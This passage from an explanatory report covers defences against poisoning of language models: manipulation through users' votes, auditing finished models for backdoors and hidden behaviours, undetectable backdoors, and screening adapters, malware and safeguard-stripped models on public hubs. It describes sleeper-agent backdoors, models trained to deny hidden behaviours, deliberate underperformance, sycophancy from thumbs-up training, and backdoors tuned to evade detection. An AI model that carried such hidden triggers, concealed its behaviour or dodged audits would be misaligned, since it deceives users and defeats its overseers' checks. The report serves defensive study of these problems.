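That number is hardest to estimate when the raters are a chatbot's own users, who can often give an answer a thumbs up or down. Companies periodically retrain their models on these votes. The votes are cheap, plentiful and about real requests, but nobody vets the voters or gives them golden questions. Usually only one person sees each answer, so there is no second vote to compare with the first.

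In July 2025, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user without special access can use votes to alter a model for everyone. According to the paper, companies have regarded training on users' votes as low-risk. They expected honest votes to outweigh a few malicious ones, and they assumed that such training changes a model's style more than its knowledge. Another reason is that users vote on answers the model wrote and cannot submit their own.

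Honest ratings can also cause problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it made the model flatter users too much. The company later said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Limits on malicious accounts would not have prevented this, because the ratings came from ordinary users who liked being agreed with.

The simplest remedy for deliberate manipulation is to limit how many votes from each account enter training. With a limit of 10, someone with 25 accounts can contribute at most 250 votes. The developer can then calculate the upper bound that Yang and colleagues' defence requires, provided that it can estimate how many accounts one person could control. The limit also stops a few enthusiastic honest users from dominating the data, and it discards little data if most people vote rarely.

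The limit has to cover the account's whole history, because a company that retrains every month would otherwise accept another 10 votes from the same account each time. It also has to be a number of votes rather than a percentage. If an attack needs a few hundred examples regardless of the size of the dataset, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, 250 votes among ten million could still matter. An account limit works only as well as the barrier to opening new accounts. Wu and colleagues assume that the cost of fake accounts restricts an attacker, and a company can raise that cost by requiring a phone number or ignoring new accounts. Both measures exclude some honest users, and the company can no longer use votes from people who are not logged in.

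A company could also wait until unrelated accounts support the same change before training on it. That makes manipulation harder, but it would delay the correction of a dangerous dose that only one pharmacist notices. For factual claims, it would be better if votes prompted a vetted rater to check the answer against a source, rather than directly changing the model.

For some tasks, the developer doesn't need votes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, such as whether the final answer to a sum is correct, uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. Sharing answers between untrusted machines gives attackers another way in, as the Gensyn experiments showed, but a company that generates all the answers itself avoids this too. Rules can check a sum or run a program's tests, but they cannot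 determine whether an apology sounds sincere, so developers still need people's judgements for much of what chatbots do.

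## Auditing the finished model

An audit after training can examine the model itself, whereas a filter for data, updates or ratings has to predict whether a contribution will do harm. Poisoned data that failed to change the model no longer matters, because only the released model's behaviour affects users. An audit can also catch harm from any source, including a document that slipped past a filter, an update that secure aggregation hid from the server, a fault in the base model, or the loss of safety that can follow fine-tuning on entirely benign data.

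For many organisations, auditing the finished model is also the only check available. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, concentrated on finished models for this reason. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that organisations often get their models from vendors or public repositories and can't see the training data.

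A clean model can still be compromised after the audit. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that it can pick up a dormant instruction from its stored memory, a retrieved document or an add-on tool. A trigger can also be specific to one system, such as the name of a particular tool. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't certify it for use in an agent that reads email and runs programs.

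Flaws found in a finished model are also the hardest to repair, and Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. A company can throw the model away instead, but that is harder to do with a base model that took months to train than with a fine-tuned model that cost a hundred dollars.

Above all, the case for checking last assumes that an audit can find the harmful behaviour.

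### Why ordinary tests miss hidden behaviour

The simplest audit is to run the model on a fixed set of prompts and count the bad answers. For example, the safety test HEx-PHI consists of 330 harmful requests, and a language model judges whether the answers comply. This kind of audit can catch a model that misbehaves often, but it can't reveal a backdoor unless one of the prompts happens to contain the trigger.

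Auditors cannot try every possible trigger. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. That allows at least $32{,}000^5$, or about $3 \times 10^{22}$, triggers of five tokens. A trigger can also be a topic or a date, with no fixed wording.

Further safety training is not a reliable substitute for finding the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors and then applied several standard kinds of safety training. The backdoors remained, and one kind of training made them harder to detect.

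Draganov and colleagues recommend audits because some of their poisoned data survived every filter they tested. But their audits only sometimes detected the resulting behaviour, and did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger. An auditor needs a way to work out where to look.

### Auditing agents for fine-tuning services

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model over many steps, choosing each test based on earlier results. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built one for fine-tuning services, where a customer uploads data and a company trains its own model on it. The company has the data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, so it can give the agent all three.

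The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, can read training examples, ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question, run HEx-PHI and write small programs. It can also adapt HEx-PHI to what it has read. For example, if many training examples begin with the same odd phrase, the agent can add that phrase to every harmful request and check whether the fine-tuned model now complies while the original still refuses. It then gives a risk score from 0 to 10, and the company treats scores above a threshold as alarms.

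Egler and colleagues had the agent audit eight malicious fine-tuned models and five benign ones, 20 times each. The simulated attacker controlled only the training data, and OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the malicious datasets. With the threshold at 9, the agent raised an alarm in 56.2 percent of the audits of malicious models and 1 percent of the audits of benign ones. It detected every attack at least once.

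| What the agent could use | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| HEx-PHI | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and HEx-PHI | 35.6% |
| Training data, questions and adapted HEx-PHI | 47.7% |
| All of the row above, plus summaries of the data and running code | 56.2% |

An agent that could only ask questions found almost nothing, because it didn't know what to ask. The differences between the other rows are less certain because the threshold depends on the highest scores in only 100 benign audits, and one or two odd results can move it. When the agent had everything in the last row except the ability to run code, its detection rate was 4.2 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate but 59.5 percent at a 5 percent false positive rate.

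Some of the false alarms had a basis. One benign model, trained on text in Kashmiri, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not much use. Other alarms were mistakes, such as when the agent gave high scores to a model trained on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues also note that a skilled enough agent can get harmful answers out of an ordinary model.

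Combining several audits helped. In one version, ten agents investigated separately, and another agent read their reports and ran some tests of its own. Using only the training data and questions, this group detected 49.4 percent of the malicious models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 percent for a single agent with the same tools.

### What happens when most jobs are harmless

Suppose a company audits 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are malicious. With a detection rate of 50 percent, a little below what Egler and colleagues measured, the agent catches 50 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it also raises about 999 false alarms among the 99,900 harmless jobs, so only about one alarm in 21 is correct.

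In general, if $m$ is the share of malicious jobs, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{d\,m}{d\,m + f\,(1-m)}$$

Nobody knows the real value of $m$. If one job in 100 were malicious instead of one in 1,000, about a third of the alarms would be correct.

A company that blocked every flagged job would stop 50 malicious jobs but also 999 honest ones, and it would miss the other 50 malicious jobs. The agent is more useful for choosing which jobs people should review. It narrows 100,000 jobs to 1,049, and the share of malicious jobs among those is nearly fifty times as high. If each review took half an hour, the staff would need about 525 hours. They could start from the agent's written evidence, but a harmful answer from a model doesn't prove that the customer had bad intent.

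For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05 percent. Testing for such a low rate takes far more than five benign models. A company would need to audit about 6,000 benign models without a single false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.05 percent. The study's 1 percent rate is also uncertain. Even if the 100 benign audits had been independent, one false alarm among them would be compatible with a true rate of 5 percent, or about 5,000 false alarms in the example.

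Price is a smaller obstacle. A basic audit with training data and questions cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. The company in the example would spend about $100,000 on basic audits, or perhaps ten times as much if it used groups of agents.

### Auditing without the training data

A buyer who downloads a model usually has to audit it without the training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent does this. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version invents citations about AI safety, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

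The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. They taught the behaviour either through sample conversations or through documents describing it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit it.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then named ten behaviours the model might have. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits with an ordinary chat interface.

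The most useful addition was a tool that gives the model the beginning of a text to continue instead of a question to answer. A model that has learned to deny something in conversation may still reveal it when continuing a document. When a helper model wrote many different openings, the success rate rose to 58.0 percent. The tool did not improve the success rate when the agent had to write the openings itself, partly because the agent never used it in two thirds of the audits.

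Tools for reading or altering a model's internal activations did less well. They helped with some models, but one tool meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 percent. Models altered by this tool often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those.

Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tool sets, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits when the model had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2 percent when the model had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool improved on the chat interface by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models. An auditing tool that does well on one kind of test model may therefore fail on another.

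These figures are generous in some ways. The agent had ten guesses, and every model had something to find, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. But both Haiku 4.5 and the Sonnet 4 that Egler and colleagues used date from 2025, and an agent running on a stronger model would probably do better.

In one kind of failure, the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Summaries of earlier test conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. It is easier to check whether a model has a given behaviour than to think of the behaviour to check for.

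### Reconstructing a trigger

Some audits search for the trigger instead of the behaviour. For an image classifier, the auditor takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest change that makes the model put every picture in that class. A program can find such a change by adjusting the pixels a little at a time and keeping the adjustments that make the model more likely to choose that class. If nine classes need a change to a large part of the picture and the tenth needs only a few pixels changed in one corner, those pixels may be a trigger.

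Researchers call this trigger inversion. TrojAI, which began in 2020, compared it with weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. The programme held contests in which teams had to identify which of a set of unfamiliar models contained backdoors. The contests began with image classifiers and moved on to language models, game-playing programs and malware detectors.

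Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, although it needs much more computing power. Methods that worked for images often failed for language until the teams substantially reworked them.

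TrojAI also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that like a backdoor. So an auditor who reconstructs a working trigger has found a real weakness, but not necessarily one that an attacker planted.

Trigger inversion is much harder for large language models because tokens can't be adjusted gradually the way a pixel's brightness can. Triggers based on meaning are a further problem. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to reconstruct them from a model's internal activations, which worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

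### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers published *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scanner that avoids most of the search for a trigger. They had noticed that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from, so the scanner gets the model to repeat some of those examples and looks for the trigger in them.

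The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message. With no message to answer, the model generates one, often resembling its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings to get varied text, then groups similar outputs and extracts the character strings that recur in the largest group.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts. It gives each candidate $x$ a score, averaged over the prompts $p$ in a set $P$:

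$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how strongly the model links the prompt to the candidate. In a backdoored model, the link to the real trigger is weak because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next. This uncertainty drops sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The divergence term $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the terms, and a low total suggests that the candidate may be a trigger.

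Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates to see whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes. A candidate can do this without matching the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed hostile sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. In the missed cases, either the model had not leaked the trigger in a form the scanner could isolate, or the trigger was not among the final ten candidates.

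These results are good, but narrower than the number of models suggests. All 41 models with the fixed reply had the same trigger and the same reply, so the test covered only one backdoor of this kind. For the insecure code, the last step used a program that counts security flaws, so the auditor must already suspect that sort of harm. The scanner passed all 13 clean models, but it would have about a 5 percent chance of doing so even if its true false-positive rate were 20 percent.

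Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends its scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best when a backdoor's trigger always produces the same reply.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) tested the scanner's premise on a different sort of backdoor. The model in the study quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor.

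This doesn't refute Microsoft's results, because Haselhorst and colleagues tested one model and did not run the whole scanner, which uses more varied settings to draw out memorised text. But an obsession with Harry Potter can be expressed in many ways, so even a model that leaked many such examples might not repeat a string that the scanner could extract. The scanner is probably much better at finding fixed phrases than triggers based on meaning.

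### Comparing internal activations

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, which does not rely on memorised examples, builds on comparing a model's internal activations on the same text before and after fine-tuning. The largest differences show where fine-tuning has changed the model most. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025), in which an agent that compared activations could identify the subject of the fine-tuning data much better than agents that only asked questions.

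But ordinary fine-tuning also changes activations all over the model, which can hide the effect of a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore take a clean public model, which they call the reference, and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. The auditor then gives both models a new set of prompts and scores each prompt $x$ by the remaining difference:

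$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{sus}}(x) \rVert$$

Here $h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)$ are the reference and suspect models' activations at layer $l$. A second version of the score compares only the directions of these activations.

The auditor doesn't need to guess the trigger, because related prompts also get high scores. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. For the Voldemort model, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored highest, although none of those questions set off the backdoor. An auditor who saw that result would know to test more prompts related to Harry Potter.

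The method ranked relevant groups higher than chance would for all eight models with backdoors. It also exposed a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions. It did less well when the trigger was an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects. In two models of this kind, requests for help with crimes and weapons got the highest scores, which showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but didn't reveal the trigger strings.

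However, the paper treats the highest-ranked 5 percent of groups as outliers, and that includes about 26 of the 518 even if the model is clean. Someone has to read those groups and decide whether they form a pattern, and the paper doesn't report how often that person would wrongly suspect a clean model.

The researchers also trained versions of the Voldemort model to avoid detection by staying close to the clean model. The backdoor then worked less than half the time, but the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th. An auditor who read only the top ten would have missed the group in most of these versions. The method also requires a new round of training for every suspect model, and it lost much of its accuracy when the reference came from a different model family.

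### Backdoors that no audit can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical audit can detect certain backdoors, even with better tools. In the paper's scenario, a client pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company returns a model that works normally, but anyone with a secret key can change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

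What the proof covers depends on what the auditor can see. If the auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs, the company can hide such a backdoor in any classifier. This part of the proof relies on digital signatures, which computers use to check who wrote a message or program. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature.

If the auditor can read all the weights, the proof that a backdoor can be undetectable covers only a few simple kinds of model. The main kind uses random Fourier features. It passes its input through a large set of random waves and learns only how to combine the results. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the proof for this kind relies on the conjecture that nobody can solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors in a reasonable time. If the conjecture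 is true, nobody can tell the model with the backdoor from a clean one.

An auditor can never certify a classifier as free of backdoors just by testing its answers. But the proof shows only that some backdoors can be undetectable. The attacker in the proof runs the whole training process and chooses its random numbers, while someone who only supplies documents or ratings has no such control. The backdoors that language models learn from poisoned examples have also left traces that auditors could use, such as leaked text and triggers that work even when incomplete. The result for auditors who can read the weights doesn't extend to today's large language models either.

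A defence can also neutralise a backdoor while the model is in use, without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a method that runs the model on slightly altered copies of each input and combines the answers, so that a tiny, exact change to the input no longer triggers the backdoor. Reese and colleagues cite this work as one reason to think that repairing models could be practical even where detection is not. TrojAI added repair contests in its last year.

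### Records that help an audit

Egler and colleagues' agent did best when it could read the training data. A company that deletes customers' data as soon as training ends therefore protects their privacy but weakens its audits. It could keep the data until the audit ends, or have the agent read it before training and save a list of phrases and subjects to test. In federated learning, each hospital could do the same with its own records and send the auditor only the list, although a dishonest hospital would leave out whatever it wanted to hide.

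Keeping the original model matters too, since both the auditing agent and the comparison of activations need it as a baseline. When an outside company does the training, the client should also choose the random numbers and record them. The strongest backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof can be undetectable even to an auditor who has all the training data, because the company tampers only with the random numbers. A client that chose the numbers itself could check for this by repeating part of the training.

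## Checking adapters and merged models shared on public hubs

People who download an adapter from a public hub rarely get its training data, and access to such data made Egler and colleagues' auditing agent more effective. Nobody oversaw the training, and the hub received only a file and the uploader's description. The user then combines the adapter with a base model, and perhaps with other adapters, on a computer the hub has no access to.

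Hugging Face is too big for people to inspect by hand. It had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when Nvidia agreed to buy it, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The descriptions that come with shared models are also uneven. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute collected data on 63,288 adapters for image generators from one large platform. About 21 percent had a detailed training record. Another 45 percent listed little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word, which in image adapters is usually just the word that calls up the learned subject. Uploaders can also edit any of these records.

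A hub may check whether the file contains malicious code, whether the weights contain hidden behaviour, or whether the uploader has openly removed safeguards. A model can pass one of these checks and still fail the others.

### Malicious code in the file

Besides weights, a model's files can contain programs and instructions that can harm a computer whatever the model has learned. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, writes in *Hugging Face* that a partner company, Protect AI, scans the hub's models for malicious code and that users can see the results before they download.

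On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two sources, or about one model in 655,000. The five models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The number of victims may be much lower than the title suggests, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and downloading a file doesn't necessarily run the malware in it.

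The count of five covers only models that were online that day, all of them in GGUF, a file format popular for running language models on home computers. Two days earlier, the security company JFrog had found 13 malicious repositories of another kind, described in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled them all the same day, but the hub had shown no warning for one of them.

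Some of this malware is easier to find than a backdoor because file formats have exact rules, so a hub can look for data that shouldn't be there without knowing what it does. The loading software for safetensors, another common format, rejects a file with any unexplained data in it, while GGUF software ignores such data. Düzgün's tool can also rebuild a GGUF file without the suspicious parts and leave the weights unchanged. If a hub did this to every upload, it would not have to decide which uploaders were malicious. That matters at this scale because a scanner that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of repositories would raise about 3,300 false alarms to find five malicious models. But rebuilding could remove unusual instructions that a legitimate model needs.

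A scan result applies only to the scanned version of a file. In the larger of Düzgün's two campaigns, the uploader published the models and changed their instructions days later, so the hub would have to scan every new version. A similar problem can occur in the software that loads a model. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports flaws in a library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked a repository for unreviewed code in one step and loaded the code in another, and in one case the repository could change in the 0.3 seconds between them. Hugging Face fixed this in May 2026 by moving the check to the moment of loading.

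Users can protect themselves against later changes to a file by recording its cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anything in the file does. If the hub published the hash of the version it scanned, users could confirm that they had that version.

### Hidden behaviour in the weights

An adapter with a backdoor can have a normal file, because only its weight values are unusual. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested two ways of finding such adapters without the training data. The adapters taught a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to recognise prompts that contain hostile instructions. Lelle played an uploader who controls the training data and added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. The resulting adapter let through every hostile prompt that contained the trigger, but its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7 percent, the same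 as a clean adapter's.

In the first method, behavioural probing, the auditor runs the adapter on test prompts with various phrases added at the start and records how often each phrase changes the answer. An unusually strong effect from a single phrase is suspicious, and so is a high average effect across all the phrases. The second method, weight scanning, examines the weights without running the model, measuring how much the adapter changes each part of the network and how unevenly the changes are spread.

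Lelle reports most results as an AUC, the probability that a poisoned adapter gets a higher score than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Adapters | Behavioural probing | Weight scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.00 with phrases close to the trigger, about 0.92 without | 1.00 |
| Qwen 7B | Original threshold still worked | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Original threshold still worked | 0.56, or 1.00 with a different measure of size |

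Probing had a detection rate of 83 to 87 percent, with no false positives, when none of the probing phrases was close to the trigger. It's hard to choose phrases that cover every likely trigger. One backdoor responded 96 percent of the time to phrases that shared a rare word with its trigger, but only 17 percent of the time to phrases that shared only its form. With a different trigger, the statistic for detecting a single standout phrase failed completely.

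Weight scanning caught the adapters that probing missed on the 1.5B model, but it needs known clean adapters for comparison. Even on the same base model, a threshold set for rank-16 adapters caught no poisoned rank-8 adapters and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. A hub can read the rank from the adapter's settings and use a separate threshold for each rank, but it would also need clean examples for every base model. Probing looks more practical for a hub, though the evidence that it transfers is thin. The probing test on Llama used only four adapters, three of them poisoned.

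Both methods give a verdict on the whole adapter, so a false positive can cost a user a useful one. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, instead let the user keep a suspect adapter and reject suspicious prompts while it is running. An adapter's matrix $A$ compresses the information passing through a layer before $B$ expands it again. LoRAScan watches the compressed signal and gives each prompt a score at each place where the adapter connects to the model:

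$$s = M \log\left(1 + \frac{M}{\bar a}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the strongest signal at any word or part of a word in the prompt, and $\bar a$ is the average over the prompt. If $\bar a = 1$, the score is about 2.2 when $M = 2$ and about 24 when $M = 10$. A high score means a small part of the prompt has an unusually strong effect on the adapter, as a trigger would.

Before using the adapter, the user runs some ordinary prompts through it and selects the 5 percent of connection points whose scores vary least. For each new prompt, LoRAScan adjusts the score at each of those points for its normal level, averages the adjusted scores, and rejects the prompt if the average is far above the usual range. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or have any poisoned examples.

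Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters for five language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It rejected 98.49 percent of the prompts containing a trigger and a small share of clean prompts. The 1.5 percent of triggered prompts it missed could matter if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1.5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 46 attempts, although in practice the misses may be concentrated in a few adapters.

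Monitoring has to happen wherever the model runs, so a hub can't do it for people who download the files. The adapter must also stay separate, because once a user merges it into the base model, the model no longer computes the compressed signal that LoRAScan monitors.

### Adapters that a hub may not be able to test

Hubs cannot use behavioural probing when the output itself would be illegal. A hub that suspects an adapter can produce images of child sexual abuse may break the law by generating one to check. Africa and colleagues therefore looked for a way to tell from an adapter's weights alone what it had learned.

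Their method is based on a simple model of an adapter that has learned one subject:

$$BA \approx \gamma\, w a^\top$$

The vector $a$ represents the cue that activates the adapter, $w$ represents what the adapter adds to the image when the cue is present, and $\gamma$ is the strength of that addition. Standard linear algebra can recover the direction of $w$ from the product $BA$, as its leading left singular vector. Since this direction depends on neither the cue nor the strength, choosing another trigger word or rescaling the adapter shouldn't hide the subject. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the combined directions from several layers.

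The researchers trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces as a legal substitute for making harmful ones, and tested whether the classifier could tell children, youths and adults apart. Its average AUC was 0.993. When they trained the adapters to produce these faces only after a trigger, the average fell to 0.83, but the AUC for children was still 0.96. They then ran the classifier on 627 adapters trained on unrelated subjects, such as birds and landscapes, and it did not confidently assign any of them to an age group.

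The method made no errors in 627 cases, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5 percent. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 of the 63,288 adapters in the survey, if those resembled the test adapters. Even a correct flag isn't evidence of a crime, because an adapter for family portraits would also have learned children's faces. The study didn't test whether the method recognises adapters that combine children with sexual content. The researchers also found two ways to evade the method, which they deliberately left out of the paper.

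The classifier could still help a hub decide which adapters to review first. Reviewers could then look at the description and the uploader's other files without generating an image. Each base model needs its own classifier, as with Lelle's weight scan. Africa and colleagues found that the direction of an adapter's changes revealed its subject better than their size did, with an AUC of 0.979 compared with 0.850. Lelle's scan used only size, which may be one reason it transferred poorly, although it was meant to detect backdoors rather than an adapter's subject.

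### Openly removed safeguards

Models with their safeguards removed are easy to find because their uploaders advertise them. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, in the publication Transformer, 2026). Abliteration removes the part of a model's internal workings that makes it refuse requests, which Arditi and colleagues identified in 2024.

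Deciding which of these models to allow is harder. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that never refuses can help with all of these, but its uploader may not have designed it for any of them. In early October, the hub removed a version of the open model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Another version from the same uploader, also without safeguards, stayed online for users who accepted certain conditions. The company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had treated the two versions differently.

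There are reasonable arguments on both sides. The developer of Heretic, a tool that removes safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into an "answering machine". Security researchers also need models that will help them attack their own systems. But Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts, and in separate tests the model complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward acknowledges that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. However, a hub makes the modified model available to everyone else.

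GitHub, the main hub for sharing program code, also has to handle material with both good and bad uses. Under its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy, GitHub allows code for security research and restricts it only in rare cases of widespread abuse. Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed when it reviews AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Hugging Face's October removal would fit a rule about marketing. But if a hub judges models only by their marketing, an uploader can keep the same weights online by changing the description.

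A hub could instead measure how many harmful requests a model refuses. The uploader of the GLM-5.3 version that stayed online reports a refusal rate of 7.5 percent. This test would expose misleading descriptions, but it can't distinguish a researcher's tool from a criminal's. It would be more useful for deciding which models need access conditions than for judging uploaders. The hub should also consider what the model can do, because removing safeguards from a weak model adds much less risk than removing them from one that can write working attacks.

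### Merging and the choice of base model

Users who merge several adapters add their changes to the same base weights:

$$W' = W + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t B_t A_t$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of the base model, $B_tA_t$ is the change from adapter $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the strength at which the user applies it. The hub can check each $B_tA_t$, but the user chooses the base model, the other adapters and the strengths.

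Many adapters failed the audit in *Audit Before You Merge* only because of the base model the auditors chose. The audit covered 80 adapters, 40 search results for each of two base models, and 6 passed. An adapter passed if its settings file named exactly the chosen base model and if it changed the weights by more than a minimal amount. All six were for Llama 3.1 8B. None of the 40 for version 0.3 of Mistral 7B passed, mostly because their settings named an earlier version, with which they may work perfectly well. The 7.5 percent pass rate is not an estimate of how many adapters are safe, since the audit did not look for backdoors.

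Mismatched adapters can still seriously damage a merged model. In one of the study's tests, Llama 3.1 merged with four working adapters solved 61.5 percent of a set of school maths problems. Adding a fifth adapter, made for Llama 3, reduced this to 38.1 percent. Comparing the model's answers to ten short prompts with and without the faulty adapter revealed nothing unusual. But the adapter's settings file named Llama 3, while its page on the hub listed it for Llama 3.1. A hub could catch this kind of error automatically by comparing the two.

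### Why checking each adapter isn't enough

Adapters that each pass a safety check can still make a model unsafe when combined. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal danger score is above 1, and a harmful request scores 2. Two honest uploaders each make an adapter that happens to lower the score by 0.6. With either adapter alone, the score is 1.4 and the model refuses. With both at full strength, the score is 0.8 and the model complies. With both at half strength, the score is 1.4 again, so the result depends on a setting that neither uploader controls. Real networks are less predictable because their layers aren't linear, so the combined effect can be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

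The same thing happened with ordinary skills in *Audit Before You Merge*. In the study's main comparison, merging the four sound adapters at full strength lowered the maths score from 70.7 to 60.3 percent and a programming score from 62.8 to 44.5 percent. No adapter on its own lowered the maths score by more than 5.3 points, but their separate effects add up to roughly the whole loss. A hub that accepted any adapter that lowered the score by less than six points would have approved all four. When the adapters were merged at half strength, the maths score was 70.5 percent and the programming score was 56.1 percent.

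Malicious uploaders can exploit the same gap. *LoRango* (2026) reports that adapters can look harmless alone but misbehave when a user loads them together.

A hub cannot test every combination of adapters. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* collected 958 adapters for a single Llama model, which would make 458,403 pairs, before counting larger groups or different merging strengths. But a user who merges three adapters has only one finished model to test.

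### Who should check

Uploaders know the most about an adapter because they have the training data and know which base model they used. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the hub requires uploaders to reduce the risk of certain kinds of misuse before uploading. But malicious uploaders will ignore the rule, and honest ones may lack the skill or incentive to follow it. The hub can reduce honest mistakes by requiring a settings file that names the exact base model and, for merged models, a list of their parts.

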